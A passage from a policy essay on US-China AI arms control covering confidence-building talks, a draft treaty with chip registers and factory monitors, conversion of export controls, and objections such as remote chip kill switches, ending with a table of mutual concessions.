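Some analysts think the governments are right to start with talks. Lonergan regards the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental war. The two countries share some fears, particularly about AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 they agreed that humans must keep control of those decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests they could also exchange limited information about new threats and ways to test models for dangerous abilities.

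These steps are much easier to accept than a chip register because each government chooses what to reveal. Even the draft treaty starts with them. In its first stage, the two leaders would issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Later, the two governments would give each other confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including where the data centres are, and advance notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate binding limits.

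An incident channel works only if governments report honestly. It can prevent a misunderstanding, but it will not catch a government that wants to hide something. Delaying verification also makes it harder, because the number of unregistered chips keeps growing. The Cold War does not show that confidence-building has to be finished before arms control can start. The superpowers began negotiating over missiles in 1969, signed their agreement on accidental war in 1971, and signed the missile treaties in 1972.

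The American think tank IFP recommends that the governments use the dialogue to prepare verification without promising to accept it. It also recommends joint guidelines on managing rapid advances in AI, and cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

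### The case for converting denial tools

If the two countries agreed on limits, the United States could draw on its chipmakers' sales records, its legal power over American companies, and its experience investigating missing chips. Under the Chip Security Act, exported chips would already be subject to some kind of check. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that new chips with secure monitoring might take four years to arrive, but they think engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two years if those chips were already being tracked. They therefore want the United States to start work on location checks now.

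Export controls could also survive in a different form. Under the draft, members of the coalition could normally buy AI chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell to anyone else. China, which America now refuses to supply, could normally buy chips if it accepted monitoring. Nuclear trade works similarly, since countries without nuclear weapons must accept international inspections to get nuclear material for peaceful use.

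According to the draft, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, one company makes the machines needed to produce them, and two or three dominate the specialised memory that AI chips use. Monitors at a few factories could therefore count most new chips before anyone could hide them.

### Objections and replies

American tracking would not cover Huawei's chips, and under the Chip Security Act it would not cover chips inside the United States either, so China would learn nothing from it about its rival. The best reply to this objection is that a treaty would require registers from both countries and put monitors in Chinese factories too. But most of the evidence about China's own chips would then have to come from China, and the American system would contribute a method and some records.

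Another objection is that China first encountered location checks as a sanction and, after the H20 dispute, would distrust any new device. Supporters can answer that satellites and seismic networks also began as tools against a rival, but Soviet tolerance of satellites lasted because the Soviet Union had its own. China would likewise need its own means of checking American data centres. The November paper shows that some Chinese researchers are willing to discuss mutual checks, though they do not speak for their government.

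The third worry is that a supplier who controls a chip's firmware might be able to switch the chip off. The draft would allow devices that let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify how they were being used. China could block that decision in the council, but whoever held the digital keys might be able to act without a vote. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's large clusters. These would make the threat equal, but they would also give each side a new weapon in a crisis and hackers a very attractive target. Monitors that can report a violation but not stop a chip, such as Cankaya's network taps, are a better answer. The licensing bill that Congressman Bill Foster plans would make this worry much harder to address.

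Finally, export controls encourage China to make its own chips, so each year they continue may reduce the share of Chinese computing power that a converted system would cover. The draft would offer China legal access to better chips in return for monitoring. This would work only if China believed the supply would last, but the United States has changed its rules on the H20 and the H200, and it announced new restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit. China could also buy monitored chips while building others in secret, so the draft would halt AI chip production at any factory the coalition could not monitor.

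### What a mutual exchange would require

The table lists what each government would probably have to offer to meet these objections. It combines obligations from the draft treaty with concessions that follow from the objections.

| Subject | The United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Register the chips in its own data centres | Register Huawei's chips and smuggled American ones |
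| New chips | Share the sales records of Nvidia and other makers | Let monitors count chips leaving its factories |
| Monitoring devices | Let Chinese engineers examine the hardware and code | Accept devices that both sides have examined |
| Remote shutdown | Give up any power to disable chips alone | Give up the same power over chips it exports |
| Trade | Promise a supply of chips that it cannot cancel at will | Stop buying through smugglers and front companies |

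Some of these would be very hard to obtain. China has little reason to list smuggled chips if the United States would then prosecute the sellers, so Washington might have to offer an amnesty. TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, and Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would not want it to sign a treaty as a state. The draft suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an agreement with the United States and the international inspecting agency, although it has not joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

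China would also reveal more than it learned from an exchange of registers, because American companies already publish a good deal about their data centres. The Soviet Union objected to inspection for the same reason. This time, the United States can offer to sell chips that China wants, although that offer will be worth less as Chinese chips improve.
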